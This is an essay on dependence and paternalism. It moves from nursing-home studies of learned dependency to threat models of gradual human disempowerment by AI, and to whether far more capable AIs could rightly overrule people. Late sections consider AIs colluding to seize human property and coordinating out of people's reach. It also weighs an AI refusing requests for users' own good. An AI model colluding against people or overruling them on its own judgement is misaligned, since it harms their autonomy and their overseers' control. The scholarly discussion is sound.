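Margret Baltes, a psychologist in Berlin, studied ordinary mornings in nursing homes. In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) observed 17 staff members and 36 residents and recorded what each did in sequence. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980) also studied how staff responded when residents looked after themselves and when they didn't.

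In these studies, Baltes found that staff reliably helped residents who acted dependently and mostly ignored those who did things for themselves. She and Hans-Werner Wahl later called the first pattern a "dependency-support script". *The distinctiveness of human aging II* explains that carers who follow this script treat old people as needing support whether or not they do, which can create the need.

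Residents can have a good reason to accept help they don't need. Baltes and Carstensen note in *The Process of Successful Ageing* (1996) that dependence can secure social contact. Suppose a woman can button her own blouse. If she does, she gets dressed alone, but if she fumbles, an aide comes and talks to her for ten minutes. She might sensibly decide that the company is worth more to her than dressing herself. After a year of this, she may no longer be able to do up the buttons.

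The pattern is at least partly reversible. Baltes and Carstensen describe a 1994 study in which Baltes's team trained carers to balance residents' need for help against their independence. The carers began encouraging residents to do things for themselves, and the residents did more. The residents were no younger, so age cannot have caused all of their earlier dependence. Baltes and Carstensen conclude that many old people live in a world of "underdemand rather than overdemand". In terms of H and D, their surroundings demand much less than they can do, and their ability declines towards what is demanded.

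*Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* recommends similar training for carers of people with dementia. The carers learn to divide a task into steps and to begin with the lightest prompt, helping more only if that fails. The study warns that staff need enough time to do this. An aide who has to get a corridor of residents to breakfast may know that she is helping too much but lack the time to let them do more themselves.

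### The houseplants

The best-known study in this field, Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), compared residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, offered them choices and gave each of them a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff looked after the residents' plants.

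Three weeks later, the residents on the fourth floor were more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, their average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. But only 45 people, about half of those in the study, provided these scores.

The study became famous for its 18-month follow-up, in which Rodin and Langer reported that 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (15 percent against 30). They reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score measures how large a difference is relative to the variation expected from chance, and researchers usually call anything above 1.96 statistically significant.

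The calculation was wrong. A year later, the journal printed a correction, cutting the score to about 1.7 and calling for a more cautious interpretation. Green (2014), a psychologist in Toronto, gives the corrected P value as 0.08 and doubts the journal would have published the result with that figure. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, notes that more than 900 works have cited the paper, but possibly only three have cited the correction.

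Hall concludes that there was no true effect on deaths, which goes too far. Green calculates that the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor. With only 20 deaths, the usual margin of error runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the plants and choices may have done nothing or saved several lives.

How the researchers assigned people to groups is a bigger problem. They chose at random which floor got which treatment, but the residents stayed where they were, so the study compares just one floor with another. Hall suggests that the fourth floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff. Langer and Rodin had picked two floors with similar residents, but they couldn't rule out every such difference, and correcting the arithmetic doesn't rule them out either.

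Researchers would learn more by repeating the experiment in many homes than by arguing about one. Baltes's staff training supports the idea that a less protective home can make residents more independent, but it provides no evidence on whether they live longer. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* pools other studies and finds that residents who feel more autonomous tend to have greater well-being, across countries and ages.

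Those residents were also more willing to rely on staff. People may find it easier to accept help when they aren't ashamed of needing it and don't expect the helper to take over. Or residents with kind carers may both feel freer and ask for more help. Either way, depending on others and running one's own life seem to go together more often than one might expect.

### Asking for an arm to reach the piano

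Baltes and Carstensen give the example of an old person who asks for help walking to the music room. If her main goal is to keep playing the piano, the request makes sense because it saves her strength for that. If her main goal is to keep her legs strong, she should walk by herself. An observer who saw only the request could not tell whether it was good for her.

The example comes from their theory of how people age well, *selective optimisation with compensation*. People narrow their goals, put more effort into the ones they keep, and find other ways to reach them. An old marathon runner might enter fewer races, run only against his own age group, warm up for longer, and improve his diet. Delegating a task can be part of such a plan, so Baltes did not treat all dependence as a failure, even though she spent years showing how carers produce it.

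The woman who fumbles with her buttons is harder to classify. She too is giving up something she values less for something she values more. But she has to make the trade only because the staff give so little attention to residents who manage by themselves. If an aide came to talk to her anyway, she could have the company and keep the skill.

### What makes dependence a choice

The cases suggest four conditions for calling dependence chosen: the person has a real alternative, knows what they are giving up, is free from pressure, and can reverse the decision.

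The pianist has a real alternative if she could still get to the music room by herself, perhaps slowly or with a walking frame. The woman with the buttons has a poor one, because she can keep her skill only by being lonely. The home could easily give her a better alternative, so it can't defend itself by saying that she prefers being dressed to dressing herself.

The pianist also needs to know that she will probably lose strength in her legs. Such losses can be hard to foresee. Few people would guess that four friendly sessions of help with a jigsaw might leave them worse at it than no sessions, and a helper who doesn't know this can't warn them.

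Residents can be pressured into accepting help without being threatened. An aide who looks at her watch while a man struggles with his sleeve is putting pressure on him, and so is a home that gives residents more company when they do less for themselves. A useful test is whether a resident would still accept the help if refusing it meant losing only the help itself.

People can freely choose a dependence that they can't later undo. A woman of 80 who sells her car and lets her licence lapse may have thought about it carefully, with no pressure from anyone. By 85, she could no longer drive even if she wanted to. She chose to depend on lifts from her daughter, but because she can't give them up now, her dependence is no longer chosen.

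All four conditions come in degrees. A person's alternatives can be better or worse, and regaining independence is often slow and tiring rather than impossible. A month of physiotherapy might restore the pianist's legs after one winter but not after five.

### Whose choice is it?

The pianist decides for herself, and her own legs get weaker. Humanity doesn't decide as a single person does. A hospital board may buy software that reads scans, so trainees never learn to read them, and the patients who might suffer as a result may be children now. Saying that "humanity chose" this would hide the fact that the people who made the decision are not the people who might be harmed by it.

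Some people's choices can also remove an alternative for others. If most of a bank's customers prefer its AI assistant, the bank may close its branches. The customers who switched did so without pressure, while the branches were still open, and none of them decided that an old man who liked his branch should lose it. But he now has no branch to go to.

We also don't know much about what people are giving up. The experiments on programmers and students lasted hours or days, while dependence on AI might last for generations. A warning about long-term effects would have to be vague, and people tend to ignore vague warnings about useful products.

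A vote after an open debate is probably the closest a society can come to choosing as a single person does. People can hear about the drawbacks and reject the plan, and a later vote can reverse the decision. But the losing side has to live with the result, and people in other countries don't get a vote even if the technology changes their lives too.

Later generations don't get to choose either. This isn't always objectionable. Hardly anyone alive today chose to depend on electricity, and few people in a modern city could manage for long without it, but most would surely have agreed to it if asked. Perhaps people in 2100 would say the same about AI.

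But their approval might be worth less than it seems. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, discusses Ray Bradbury's 1950 story *The Veldt*, about a family whose automated house does everything for them. The father has removed a picture-painting machine so that his son will learn to paint. The boy objects that he wants only to look, listen and smell, and asks what else there is to do. The boy approves of the house wholeheartedly, but it has left him unable to imagine much else.

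We can't ask people who don't exist yet whether they accept this dependence, and we can't fully trust their later approval if they never knew an alternative. But we can leave them a way to reverse it, and between generations that has to largely take the place of the consent we would seek from living adults. It would require that some people still have the skills, that there are still places to learn them, and that people still have enough control over their institutions to change course.

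### Gradual disempowerment

Pressure can come from competition as well as from other people's intentions. Imagine two shipping companies whose managers could hand over all their decisions to AI. The managers value staying in charge at 4 units of profit. The table shows how much each company's managers value each outcome, with the profit in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| | Company B keeps people in charge | Company B hands over to AI |
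|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps people in charge** | A: 14 (10), B: 14 (10) | A: 9 (5), B: 16 (16) |
| **Company A hands over to AI** | A: 16 (16), B: 9 (5) | A: 11 (11), B: 11 (11) |

Whatever B does, A's managers do better by handing over. They get 16 instead of 14 if B keeps people in charge, and 11 instead of 9 if B hands over too. The same is true for B, so both hand over and end up with 11, when they could have had 14 by keeping people in charge. Their profits have risen from 10 to 11, so anyone who looked only at the accounts would think things had improved.

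Every manager acted voluntarily, and none would say that anyone had forced them. But the test for pressure was whether they would still have accepted the help if refusing had meant losing only the help. Here they could also have lost half their profit to their competitor.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Ordinary people therefore have some influence even where nobody asks for their opinion, since they can strike, refuse to pay or stop listening.

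AI could remove this influence by doing the same things better or more cheaply. A company that insists on human workers loses business, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to regain control even if no one votes to give it away and nobody ever builds an AI that plots against people.

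An optimist could reply that people can see a trap like this and agree to stay out of it. The two shipping companies would both gain from a law that made them keep people in charge, just as fishing fleets gain from a quota that prevents overfishing. If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could warn people early and help them negotiate such agreements. People would still own the companies and elect the governments, even if they no longer worked for them.

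This reply is good for two companies under one government but weaker for rival countries, which have no government above them to enforce a deal. It also requires people to make the rules while companies and governments still need them enough to listen. Shares and votes are valuable only as long as somebody enforces the rules about them. Nobody has shown how quickly human influence would shrink, or that it would shrink so far that people couldn't regain it, so *Gradual Disempowerment* is better read as a description of a danger than as a prediction.

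Even if the danger never arises, the argument weakens one defence of dependence on AI, which is that people chose it. They could have taken each step willingly without choosing where the steps led.

### Care and spoiling

An AI that wanted to look after people well would need some way to tell caring for them from spoiling them, since both can consist of giving people what they ask for. Christian thinks true care includes empowering people to care for one another and "to no longer need care". He contrasts this with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live alone in small apartments while a machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and connects them by video. The machine meets many of their needs, but they can't live without it, and they have almost stopped looking after each other.

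Christian relates this to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method of training AI in which a system infers a person's goal from what she does and then helps her achieve it. For example, a robot could hand her a cup she is reaching for. But if the person were a compulsive gambler, the system would infer that he wanted to gamble and help him do it, whereas a good carer sometimes has to refuse.

Christian considers several grounds for refusing a request. It might conflict with what other people want, as when someone asks for help to build a bomb. The person might later be grateful for the refusal. She might have conflicting goals, and the carer might serve the "higher" one by refusing. Or what she wants might be bad for her, regardless of what she thinks.

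The argument for overriding someone's wishes because their future self would approve is convincing for a small child holding a fork near an electrical socket, since any parent can predict what the child will think as an adult. It is much less convincing for a healthy woman of 40, who is already an adult. If an AI refused to plan her holiday because she would later be glad to have practised planning, it would be paternalistic, overruling her current views on a guess about her future ones. The right to refuse such care matters as much as the care itself. A gambler who set himself a limit on a calmer day is different, because the AI can hold him to his own decision.

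Christian accepts that his standard can't apply in the same form to the dying, because a carer can prepare them for what is coming but can't make them independent. The standard also needs adjusting for people who have always managed for themselves, since they have no lost independence to regain but could still become dependent.

### Helping someone who was never impaired

Avorn and Langer warned against help "beyond clinical requirements". For a resident with a shortfall, this is fairly clear advice to find out what she can't do and help with that. But the rule fails for someone with no shortfall, because she has no clinical requirements and it would forbid helping her at all. Nobody wrongs a woman who could do her own tax return but pays an accountant because she would rather be in the garden.

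The norm is justified because too much help can take away, without a person's agreement, an ability she would have wanted to keep. This reason doesn't depend on age or illness, so it also applies to people who were never impaired, and they may even have more to lose. The carer's licence to withhold help for the person's own good doesn't carry over as easily. A physiotherapist may refuse to fetch a patient's stick because they have agreed that he should practise walking, but a healthy adult has made no such agreement with her AI.

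For such a person, the norm should therefore restrict how an AI helps more than how much it helps. The AI should tell her when a kind of help is likely to weaken a skill, and leave the choice to her. It shouldn't make its attention, or anything else she values, depend on her letting it take over. If she wants to know what she can still do alone, the AI should make that easy to find out. It can also wait while she tries, since, unlike nursing-home staff, it doesn't have other residents waiting for help.

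But if a whole society depends on AI, the degree of dependence matters too, because one person who agrees to rely on AI isn't agreeing on behalf of a child who will need someone to learn from. Keeping enough teachers is a job for governments and professions, since doing what each user asks won't lead an assistant to maintain that supply.

A decline in humanity's abilities would be easier to explain than a decline in a nursing-home resident's. When a resident can no longer dress herself, her carers can always put it down to her age, and they may be right. If people in general become less able after a few decades of help from AI, old age can't be the reason, so the help would be an obvious possible cause. The companies that provide it could start measuring now what people can do without it, while many people who learned without it are still around for comparison.

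## An enhanced majority and the right of ordinary people to decide

An aide who dresses a nursing-home resident takes over a task. If the resident has dementia, her relatives or a court may also take over her decisions, such as whether to sell her house or have an operation. Taking over her decisions is *paternalism*, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good. Most people accept it here because she can no longer make the decisions herself. Her relatives could also argue that they would decide better than she would, but that reason would also apply to all healthy adults if an AI made better decisions than they did.

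The American philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a version of this problem in a 1979 article about paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities. He returned to it in a 2009 chapter, this time considering that technology might make some people far more intelligent than the rest.

### From disability to enhancement

An adult with a mild intellectual disability can usually hold a conversation, do a job and say what she wants. Other people may still control her money, on the ground that she isn't intelligent enough to manage it. Wikler asks whether those people could object if someone much more intelligent said the same about them.

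Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) summarise the later version in *Human Enhancement Ethics*. Wikler begins by granting that people differ in intelligence. Believers in equality can accept this, because they claim that all competent adults should have the same civic status, whatever their abilities. But societies withhold part of that status from adults they judge incompetent. They may stop these adults from voting or making certain financial decisions, or restrict where they go.

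Wikler then supposes that enhancement produces a large population of people who are as far above ordinary people as ordinary people are above those whom society now judges incompetent. If a gap of that size entitles the ordinary majority to restrict people below it, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also entitle the enhanced to restrict ordinary people. Wikler tentatively agrees that it would, and thinks the enhanced might in some circumstances have a duty to treat ordinary people paternalistically.

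If ordinary people were enough like toddlers, enhanced people would have a duty to step in, not just permission, and leaving them alone would be neglect. A babysitter who lets a toddler wander into the road can't defend herself by saying that she respected his choice.

Such a society could come about without anyone planning it. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy in which genetic enhancement is safe, voluntary and affordable. Many people still refuse it because they distrust the government, scientists and companies involved, much as some people refused COVID-19 vaccines. They then fall behind without losing any ability. AI could create the same gap without anyone changing their genes.

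### Comparative and threshold competence

Whether the argument works depends on what makes a person competent. On the *comparative competence* view, a person's right to decide for herself depends on how her abilities compare with those of others. On the *threshold competence* view, she has that right once her abilities reach a sufficient level, however able others are.

Suppose a single number could measure intelligence, and three groups of people score 60, 100 and 140. Suppose also that, on the comparative view, a gap of 40 is enough to justify restrictions.

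| | People at 60 | People at 100 | People at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative competence | Restricted | Restricted | Free |
| Threshold competence, with the threshold at 80 | Restricted | Free | Free |
| Threshold competence, with the threshold at 120 | Restricted | Restricted | Free |

On the comparative view, people at 100 lost the right to run their own lives when the enhanced arrived, although nothing about them had changed. Humanity would lose it in the same way once AI was far enough ahead. The enhanced would also have to give way to anyone who reached 180. Even today, the view would let a brilliant economist take charge of her plumber's savings, provided she did it for his benefit, and hardly anyone thinks she may.

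The threshold view fits better with how people treat other abilities. A learner passes her driving test if she drives safely enough, even if a racing driver would have done better. Similarly, a woman who rents a flat needs to understand that the rent is due every month and that she may lose the flat if she doesn't pay. A cleverer tenant might negotiate a lower rent, but she has no greater right to sign the lease.

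If the threshold is 80, the majority can restrict people at 60 and still object when the enhanced try to restrict the majority. Wikler's argument from consistency then seems to fail. But so far there is no reason to set the threshold at 80 rather than 120.

### The farm and the city

Whether someone has enough ability depends on what she needs it for. Wikler contrasts life on a farm with life in a city, where intelligence is a greater advantage. A man with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm, doing familiar jobs among people he has known for years. In New York he might have to deal with a landlord, a bank and many strangers who want his money. He could be competent on the farm but incompetent in the city, even though his abilities are the same in both.

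An enhanced majority would probably build a world to suit itself. Its contracts, medical choices and pension schemes might be easy for people at 140 and impossible for people at 100. The threshold would then rise to 120, and the result, shown in the table, would be the same as on the comparative view. The enhanced could sincerely say that they were restricting ordinary people because they couldn't cope, not because they were less intelligent than the enhanced. The threshold view protects people from a more able A only as long as A does not change D.

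Some writers think the threshold is already rising. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes an argument that people may need a higher IQ to live decently in a technologically sophisticated society, and that completing higher education requires an IQ of 120. That figure must be too high, because only about 9 percent of people score above 120 and a far larger share of young people in rich countries graduate. But choosing a pension plausibly takes more understanding than keeping savings in cash.

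The contrast with the farm somewhat understates what farming requires. Farmers now have to understand loans, pesticide rules and satellite-guided tractors, and even eighteenth-century farming took skills that a New Yorker sent back to it might well go hungry without. AI needn't raise the threshold, since a system that designs an incomprehensible pension could also explain it or offer a simpler one. The more able party's choices would therefore partly determine whether ordinary people fall below the threshold.

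This gives ordinary people a complaint. If a bank replaced its savings account with a contract none of its customers could follow, then asked a court to let it manage their money because they didn't understand the contract, the customers would say that the bank had made them incompetent and could have kept the old account. An enhanced majority might have much better reasons for complexity, such as curing diseases. But it would still have to show that it could neither offer ordinary people a simpler option nor help them with the complicated one before using their confusion as a reason to take over.

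People with intellectual disabilities can make the same complaint today, because the ordinary majority built its cities, tax forms and online banks to suit itself. They can reasonably claim help with the paperwork, and simpler forms where those would do. Plenty of them live well in cities with such help. They can hardly demand that everyone else return to farming, and many would hate to live on a farm themselves.

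If ordinary people would resent the enhanced for taking over their lives, Wikler's comparison therefore also gives them a reason to ask whether they take over too much from others. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an article whose title uses the term of its day, questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It favours limited guardianship, in which a guardian makes only the decisions that a person can't make for himself. A man who can't manage an inheritance may still know where he wants to live. If humanity ever needed a guardian for some decisions, this would be a reason to give the guardian only those decisions.

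### A liberal reply

The philosopher Michael Gentzel answers Wikler from within classical liberalism. He argues that this tradition allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict people of normal ability. He thinks classical liberalism could protect people who might otherwise lose their civil liberties in a society with unequal enhancement.

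The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill. As *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* explains, Mill meant his defence of liberty to apply only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". This excludes children and may also exclude old people whose minds have declined, though Mill didn't discuss them. He thought paternalistic rule could be appropriate until people were capable of listening to reason.

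A healthy woman of 40 can listen to reason however clever her neighbours are, so her competence doesn't depend on how she compares with them. This may also answer the argument about the city, because her faculties are as mature in New York as on the farm. The immigrant mothers who can't read a letter from their son's school are in a similar position, and nobody proposes to put them under guardianship. They need a translation, and a liberal can say that ordinary people in an enhanced city would need something similar.

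But Mill also excluded what he called "backward" societies, and he spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. So people who thought themselves more advanced have already used a test of maturity against millions of competent adults. An enhanced majority or the developers of an AI could repeat the mistake in good faith.

Gentzel's argument also protects people's liberty better than their ability to use it. If his argument is right, AI would gain no authority over people merely by surpassing them. But their decisions might still stop having the effects they intended, unless somebody explained the choices to them. Someone who is free to sign a contract she can't understand, for example, can be cheated.

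### How the law tests an old person's capacity

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, is a practical example of threshold competence. Suppose an 82-year-old woman is in hospital after a fall. She wants to go home, where there are steep stairs, but her son and doctors want her to move into a care home.

They must begin by presuming that she can decide for herself. She doesn't have to prove it, and nobody may conclude otherwise merely from her age. If they doubt this, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. They might talk to her in the morning, when she is less tired, or find her hearing aid and use simpler words. They also can't treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. She may know the stairs are a risk and prefer that risk to the care home.

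Others may make the decision for her only if she cannot make it herself. They must then act in her best interests, taking account of her wishes and values, and consider whether something less restrictive, such as a second handrail and a daily visit, might be enough.

The test concerns one decision at one time. To pass, she must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice. An expert on falls could probably weigh the risks of the stairs better than she can, but the result does not depend on whether somebody else would decide better.

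Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, gives two reasons for presuming that people are competent. Checking everybody's competence for every decision would be impossible and, more fundamentally, people can treat one another as moral equals only if they presume it. In practice, doctors often investigate a patient's competence only when she refuses the treatment they think best. Den Hartogh defends this because examining everyone would be far more paternalistic.

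If refusing advice is a reason to doubt a patient's competence, a patient whose adviser is much more able might be unable to refuse without being judged incompetent. An AI that was usually right would have a reason to doubt anyone who rejected its advice, and Bognar's enhanced citizens might say that nobody competent would have refused enhancement. The rule that an unwise decision does not by itself prove incompetence is a partial safeguard, since the AI or the enhanced citizens would need some evidence besides the refusal.

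Under another clause of the Act, a person lacks capacity only if she can't decide because of "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". Because decisions had become harder, ordinary people in Wikler's enhanced city might be unable to understand and weigh many of them, but there would be nothing wrong with their minds. As the law stands, that inability wouldn't be enough to let anyone take the decisions away from them.

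Much would then depend on what counts as an impairment. Doctors identify impairments partly by comparing people with what is normal, so after a few generations of enhancement they might list an IQ of 100 as a disorder. A test for impairment would in effect become a test of how competent someone is compared with others. This is less of a danger with AI, because nobody would count machines when working out what is normal for a human mind.

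Support before substitution may be the most useful of these rules for AI, because an AI could explain a discharge plan at any hour, in any language and as many times as she liked. It would therefore have to explain a great deal before it could honestly claim to have taken all practicable steps.

### Why a threshold may not be enough

Den Hartogh doubts that any threshold of ability can settle who should decide. The ability to make decisions comes in degrees, so someone has to choose how much is enough. If only the value of running one's own life mattered, he argues, it would be enough to tell the options apart and pick one. Many people with dementia can do that. Anyone who demands more is already giving weight to something else, such as the harm a bad decision could do.

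Den Hartogh would rather openly weigh a person's ability, how much harm the decision could do her, how much it matters by her own values, and how severely interference would restrict her. Making a man wear a helmet on a moped is a minor intrusion, while locking him up or medicating him by force is a grave one. Den Hartogh would therefore stop sorting people into the competent and the incompetent, and give up the usual distinction between *soft* paternalism, towards the incompetent, and the *hard* paternalism towards the competent that many liberals reject in all cases.

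Den Hartogh considers a simple version of his theory, on which a person gets to decide once we have more reason to rely on her judgement of her interests than on our own. This test of comparative competence would always favour a sufficiently able AI. He rejects it as a complete account because it would let people interfere whenever they were sure that someone was making a mistake. Governing oneself has value even when it leads to worse decisions, and it is the basis of a person's social standing. A woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook or spend her own money feels that they no longer treat her as an equal. To respect her, they may have to allow her some mistakes that harm her.

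This helps humanity in one respect, because the value a woman gets from deciding where to live doesn't shrink when an AI gets better at choosing houses. But den Hartogh gives up the absolute protection Gentzel wants. He allows others to overrule even an able adult if the harm is great enough and the intrusion small enough. An AI that foresaw harms people had missed would find more occasions to overrule them, and it might also be the one estimating the harm.

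Den Hartogh sees a similar danger among humans. He admits that people often misjudge someone's "real" interests, and calls this the strongest argument for making ability the only test, at least in law. An AI might misjudge these interests less often, but people who couldn't follow its reasoning would find it hard to tell when it had. So someone could agree with him about ethics and still want developers to build a fixed threshold into AI systems.

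Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, also doubt that a single threshold is enough, but they object to raising it when a decision is dangerous. They argue that complexity is what makes a decision hard, and that dangerous decisions can be simple. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, and she wants it. But she can't weigh an extra X-ray's small chance of correcting the diagnosis against its tiny risk of cancer and a charge from her insurer. Under a standard that rises with risk, she could be allowed to decide about the X-ray but not the surgery, even though the surgery is the decision she is able to make.

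Their own solution is to separate two rights that are usually combined under competence. A person has the power to give consent if she can value things, which means finding them worthwhile and treating that as a reason to act. She has a claim against paternalism only if she can also be responsible for her decisions, which takes more understanding. They describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. He can't keep in mind the difference between giving blood and giving plasma, but he can still validly agree to give blood. He also believes that an experimental cancer drug will cure him, although the trial is meant to find out what the drug does to the body. It would be reasonable to stop him from deciding for himself whether to join that trial.

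Neither ability depends on how capable anyone else is. People whom AI had far surpassed would still value things and could still answer for decisions they understood. If they couldn't understand a decision, though, they could be in Medhi's position, where their agreement counts but someone may step in to protect them.

How often that happened would depend on how much a person needs to understand. Surgical patients accept the risk of an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, as long as they know what it might do to them. By that standard, people could remain responsible for many decisions they could not have worked out themselves, provided the AI described the likely results honestly.

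### Institutions that ordinary people can't follow

Paternalism concerns a person's own good, but many of humanity's decisions affect others. If a majority voted to persecute a minority, an AI could block the law to protect the victims without judging anyone incompetent. Ordinary people could therefore lose their say in public affairs even if nobody became their guardian.

In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) notes that ordinary adults are usually thought to have the right to set up democratic institutions that some disabled adults can't understand and in which children may not vote. By the same reasoning, "superenhanced" beings might have the right to introduce institutions too sophisticated for us to take part in effectively. Their arrival would then make it permissible to harm us in a way that is impermissible now, and Douglas suggests that this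 might itself count as a harm. He offers the argument as something that "might be thought", without endorsing it.

The comparison with children is weak, because children grow up. Douglas also mentions written language, and says many of us would think earlier generations had decisive reasons to develop it, even though it did some harm. Writing must have put people who couldn't read at a disadvantage, but they or their children could learn. Ordinary people could not learn to take part in institutions that were beyond human ability, so excluding them would need a stronger justification than developing writing did.

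Disabled adults are the closer comparison, but English law doesn't exclude them as thoroughly as the argument suggests. In England and Wales, a lack of mental capacity doesn't disqualify people from voting, and the Mental Capacity Act doesn't allow anyone else to vote on their behalf. This is workable because voting requires much less understanding than governing. Few voters could draw up a national budget, but voters can tell whether they are struggling to pay the rent, and they can vote the government out.

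People could keep that kind of control over institutions they didn't fully understand. An AI might run a health service in ways no human could follow, while people kept the right to replace it if too many patients died. To use that right, they would need figures on those deaths that didn't come from the AI, and an alternative to replace it with.

AI also differs from Douglas's superenhanced beings because it may not have interests. Enhanced people would be citizens, and they could object that simple institutions held them back. If AI systems have no interests, the only good reason to adopt institutions too complex for people to understand is that people would be better off under them, since they might bring better medicine or fewer wars. People would then be giving up some of their influence in return for these benefits, and they would have a strong claim to decide whether the exchange was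 worth it.

### Would superior beings count for more?

All these replies assume that ordinary people would still matter as much as their superiors. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and David DeGrazia disagree about whether they would. Their dispute is about *moral status*, which is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Many people think, for example, that a human has a higher moral status than a mouse.

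DeGrazia argues that genetic enhancement could produce beings so superior to us that we might call them "post-persons". Buchanan replies that they would not have a higher moral status than ours. He thinks moral status has a threshold, and that any being who can be accountable for reasons is above it. Superior beings might be more morally admirable than us, but some humans are already more admirable than others, and we don't give them more rights.

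DeGrazia objects that anyone who accepts one threshold, between persons and other sentient beings, should accept that there could be another above us. He tentatively prefers to abandon levels altogether. All sentient beings would then have moral status, and differences in their interests and capacities would justify some differences in how we treat them. Buchanan answers that if DeGrazia keeps the threshold, he has not said where a second one would lie. If he gives it up, Buchanan argues, then among beings who can be accountable for reasons, those with more of that capacity have higher status, even when all of them are human.

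Buchanan's view is the more comforting one, and it is a little suspect because humans drew the line and put themselves just above it. But accountability is not an arbitrary place to draw it, because two people who can give each other reasons can make agreements, complain and apologise, even if one is much slower than the other. An AI that could explain its decisions to people and listen to their objections would have evidence that it and they were still on the same side of the line.

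Even a higher moral status wouldn't give AI the authority that Wikler's argument would. It might put an AI's interests ahead of ours when they conflict, as when a lifeboat has one seat left. But paternalism is supposed to benefit the person being overruled, and having the strongest claim to the seat doesn't give a passenger any more right than others have to decide whether an old woman should go home, where she might fall on the stairs.

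## Retirees among much richer neighbours

An old woman who goes home from hospital can pay for a handrail and a daily visit if she owns her flat and has a pension. Her neighbours don't have to love her or owe her anything, as long as they leave her property alone. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that people aim for this kind of relationship with AI. Moravec had also promised humanity a comfortable retirement, but he relied on "tame" machines to provide it, whereas Hanson relies on property and the law that protects it.

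### Choosing a country to retire to

Hanson compares living alongside AI to moving abroad. A woman who had to leave her country would want a place where people would pay for her skills, goods were cheap and thieves were rare. She would hardly choose a country so that she could feel superior to its stupid and sickly people, or because of how its people answered surveys about their values. If she were retiring, she would worry less about her skills, but prices and safety would matter just as much.

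In Hanson's view, people will be in the retired woman's position once AI is vastly more capable than they are. They will have few skills to sell, but they could live well on what they own. He thinks that as long as the machines respect property, people needn't care much what else the machines want.

This arrangement suits a humanity that has fallen behind AI but not declined. A woman keeps her right to her flat when a cleverer family moves in next door, because that right doesn't depend on how able she is compared with her neighbours. It works less well for a parent who has declined, since someone with dementia may own a flat and still be unable to deal with the electricity bill.

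### Why nobody robs the retired

Some of Hanson's readers objected that robots would exterminate people. He replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that people today could, in principle, gang up on any small group. Workers, for example, could kill all the retirees to save the cost of supporting them. He gave several reasons why they don't.

Organising an attack to seize retirees' property takes a lot of resources, so the retirees must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people have attacked one group, they can more easily attack another, so every attacker has to fear being next. Retirees also live among everyone else, so they would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Many other people would object because they care about the retirees or do business with them.

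The fear of being next could outweigh the gain from seizing retirees' wealth. Suppose a society has 50 groups that own 20 units of wealth each, and retirees are one of them. If the other 49 seize the retirees' wealth and share it equally, each gains about 0.4. A group that became the next victim would lose 20. So if the first attack raises a group's risk of being next by more than about 2 percentage points, the group can expect to lose more than it gained. This estimate leaves out the group's share of any later loot, which would favour attacking, and the wealth destroyed in fighting or spent on guards, which would count against it.

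Now suppose the other 49 groups are AIs that own 2,000 each, while people still own 20. Each AI group would again gain 0.4, but it would have 2,000 to lose, so an extra risk of 0.02 percentage points would deter it. On this reasoning, people get safer as their neighbours get richer, contrary to what most of us would guess.

But the AIs have to believe that they might be next. If they could agree to rob humans and never one another, the risk would be zero, and even 0.4 would be worth taking. Hanson's answer is integration. In a 1994 essay about *uploads*, computer copies of human minds, he asked why short people don't rise up and kill tall people. His explanation was that they know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners.

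Hanson's argument therefore holds only if AIs gain power gradually and peacefully, respect the law at every step, and live and work among people. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that AIs and people should settle disputes through the same institutions, which should treat the two as similarly as possible.

This argument also depends on how people treat AIs. Hanson thought it would be especially unwise to treat uploads as property, but companies own today's AI systems, which can't own anything themselves. Unless that changes, AIs will have no property of their own to protect, and so no reason of this kind to defend anyone else's.

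Organising might also be much easier for AIs than for people. A thousand copies of one model might reach the same conclusion without discussing it. AIs might keep the peace among themselves by inspecting one another's code, which would not help people. Hanson's retirees are safe only if the AIs differ enough from one another to need courts, and if people can use those courts too.

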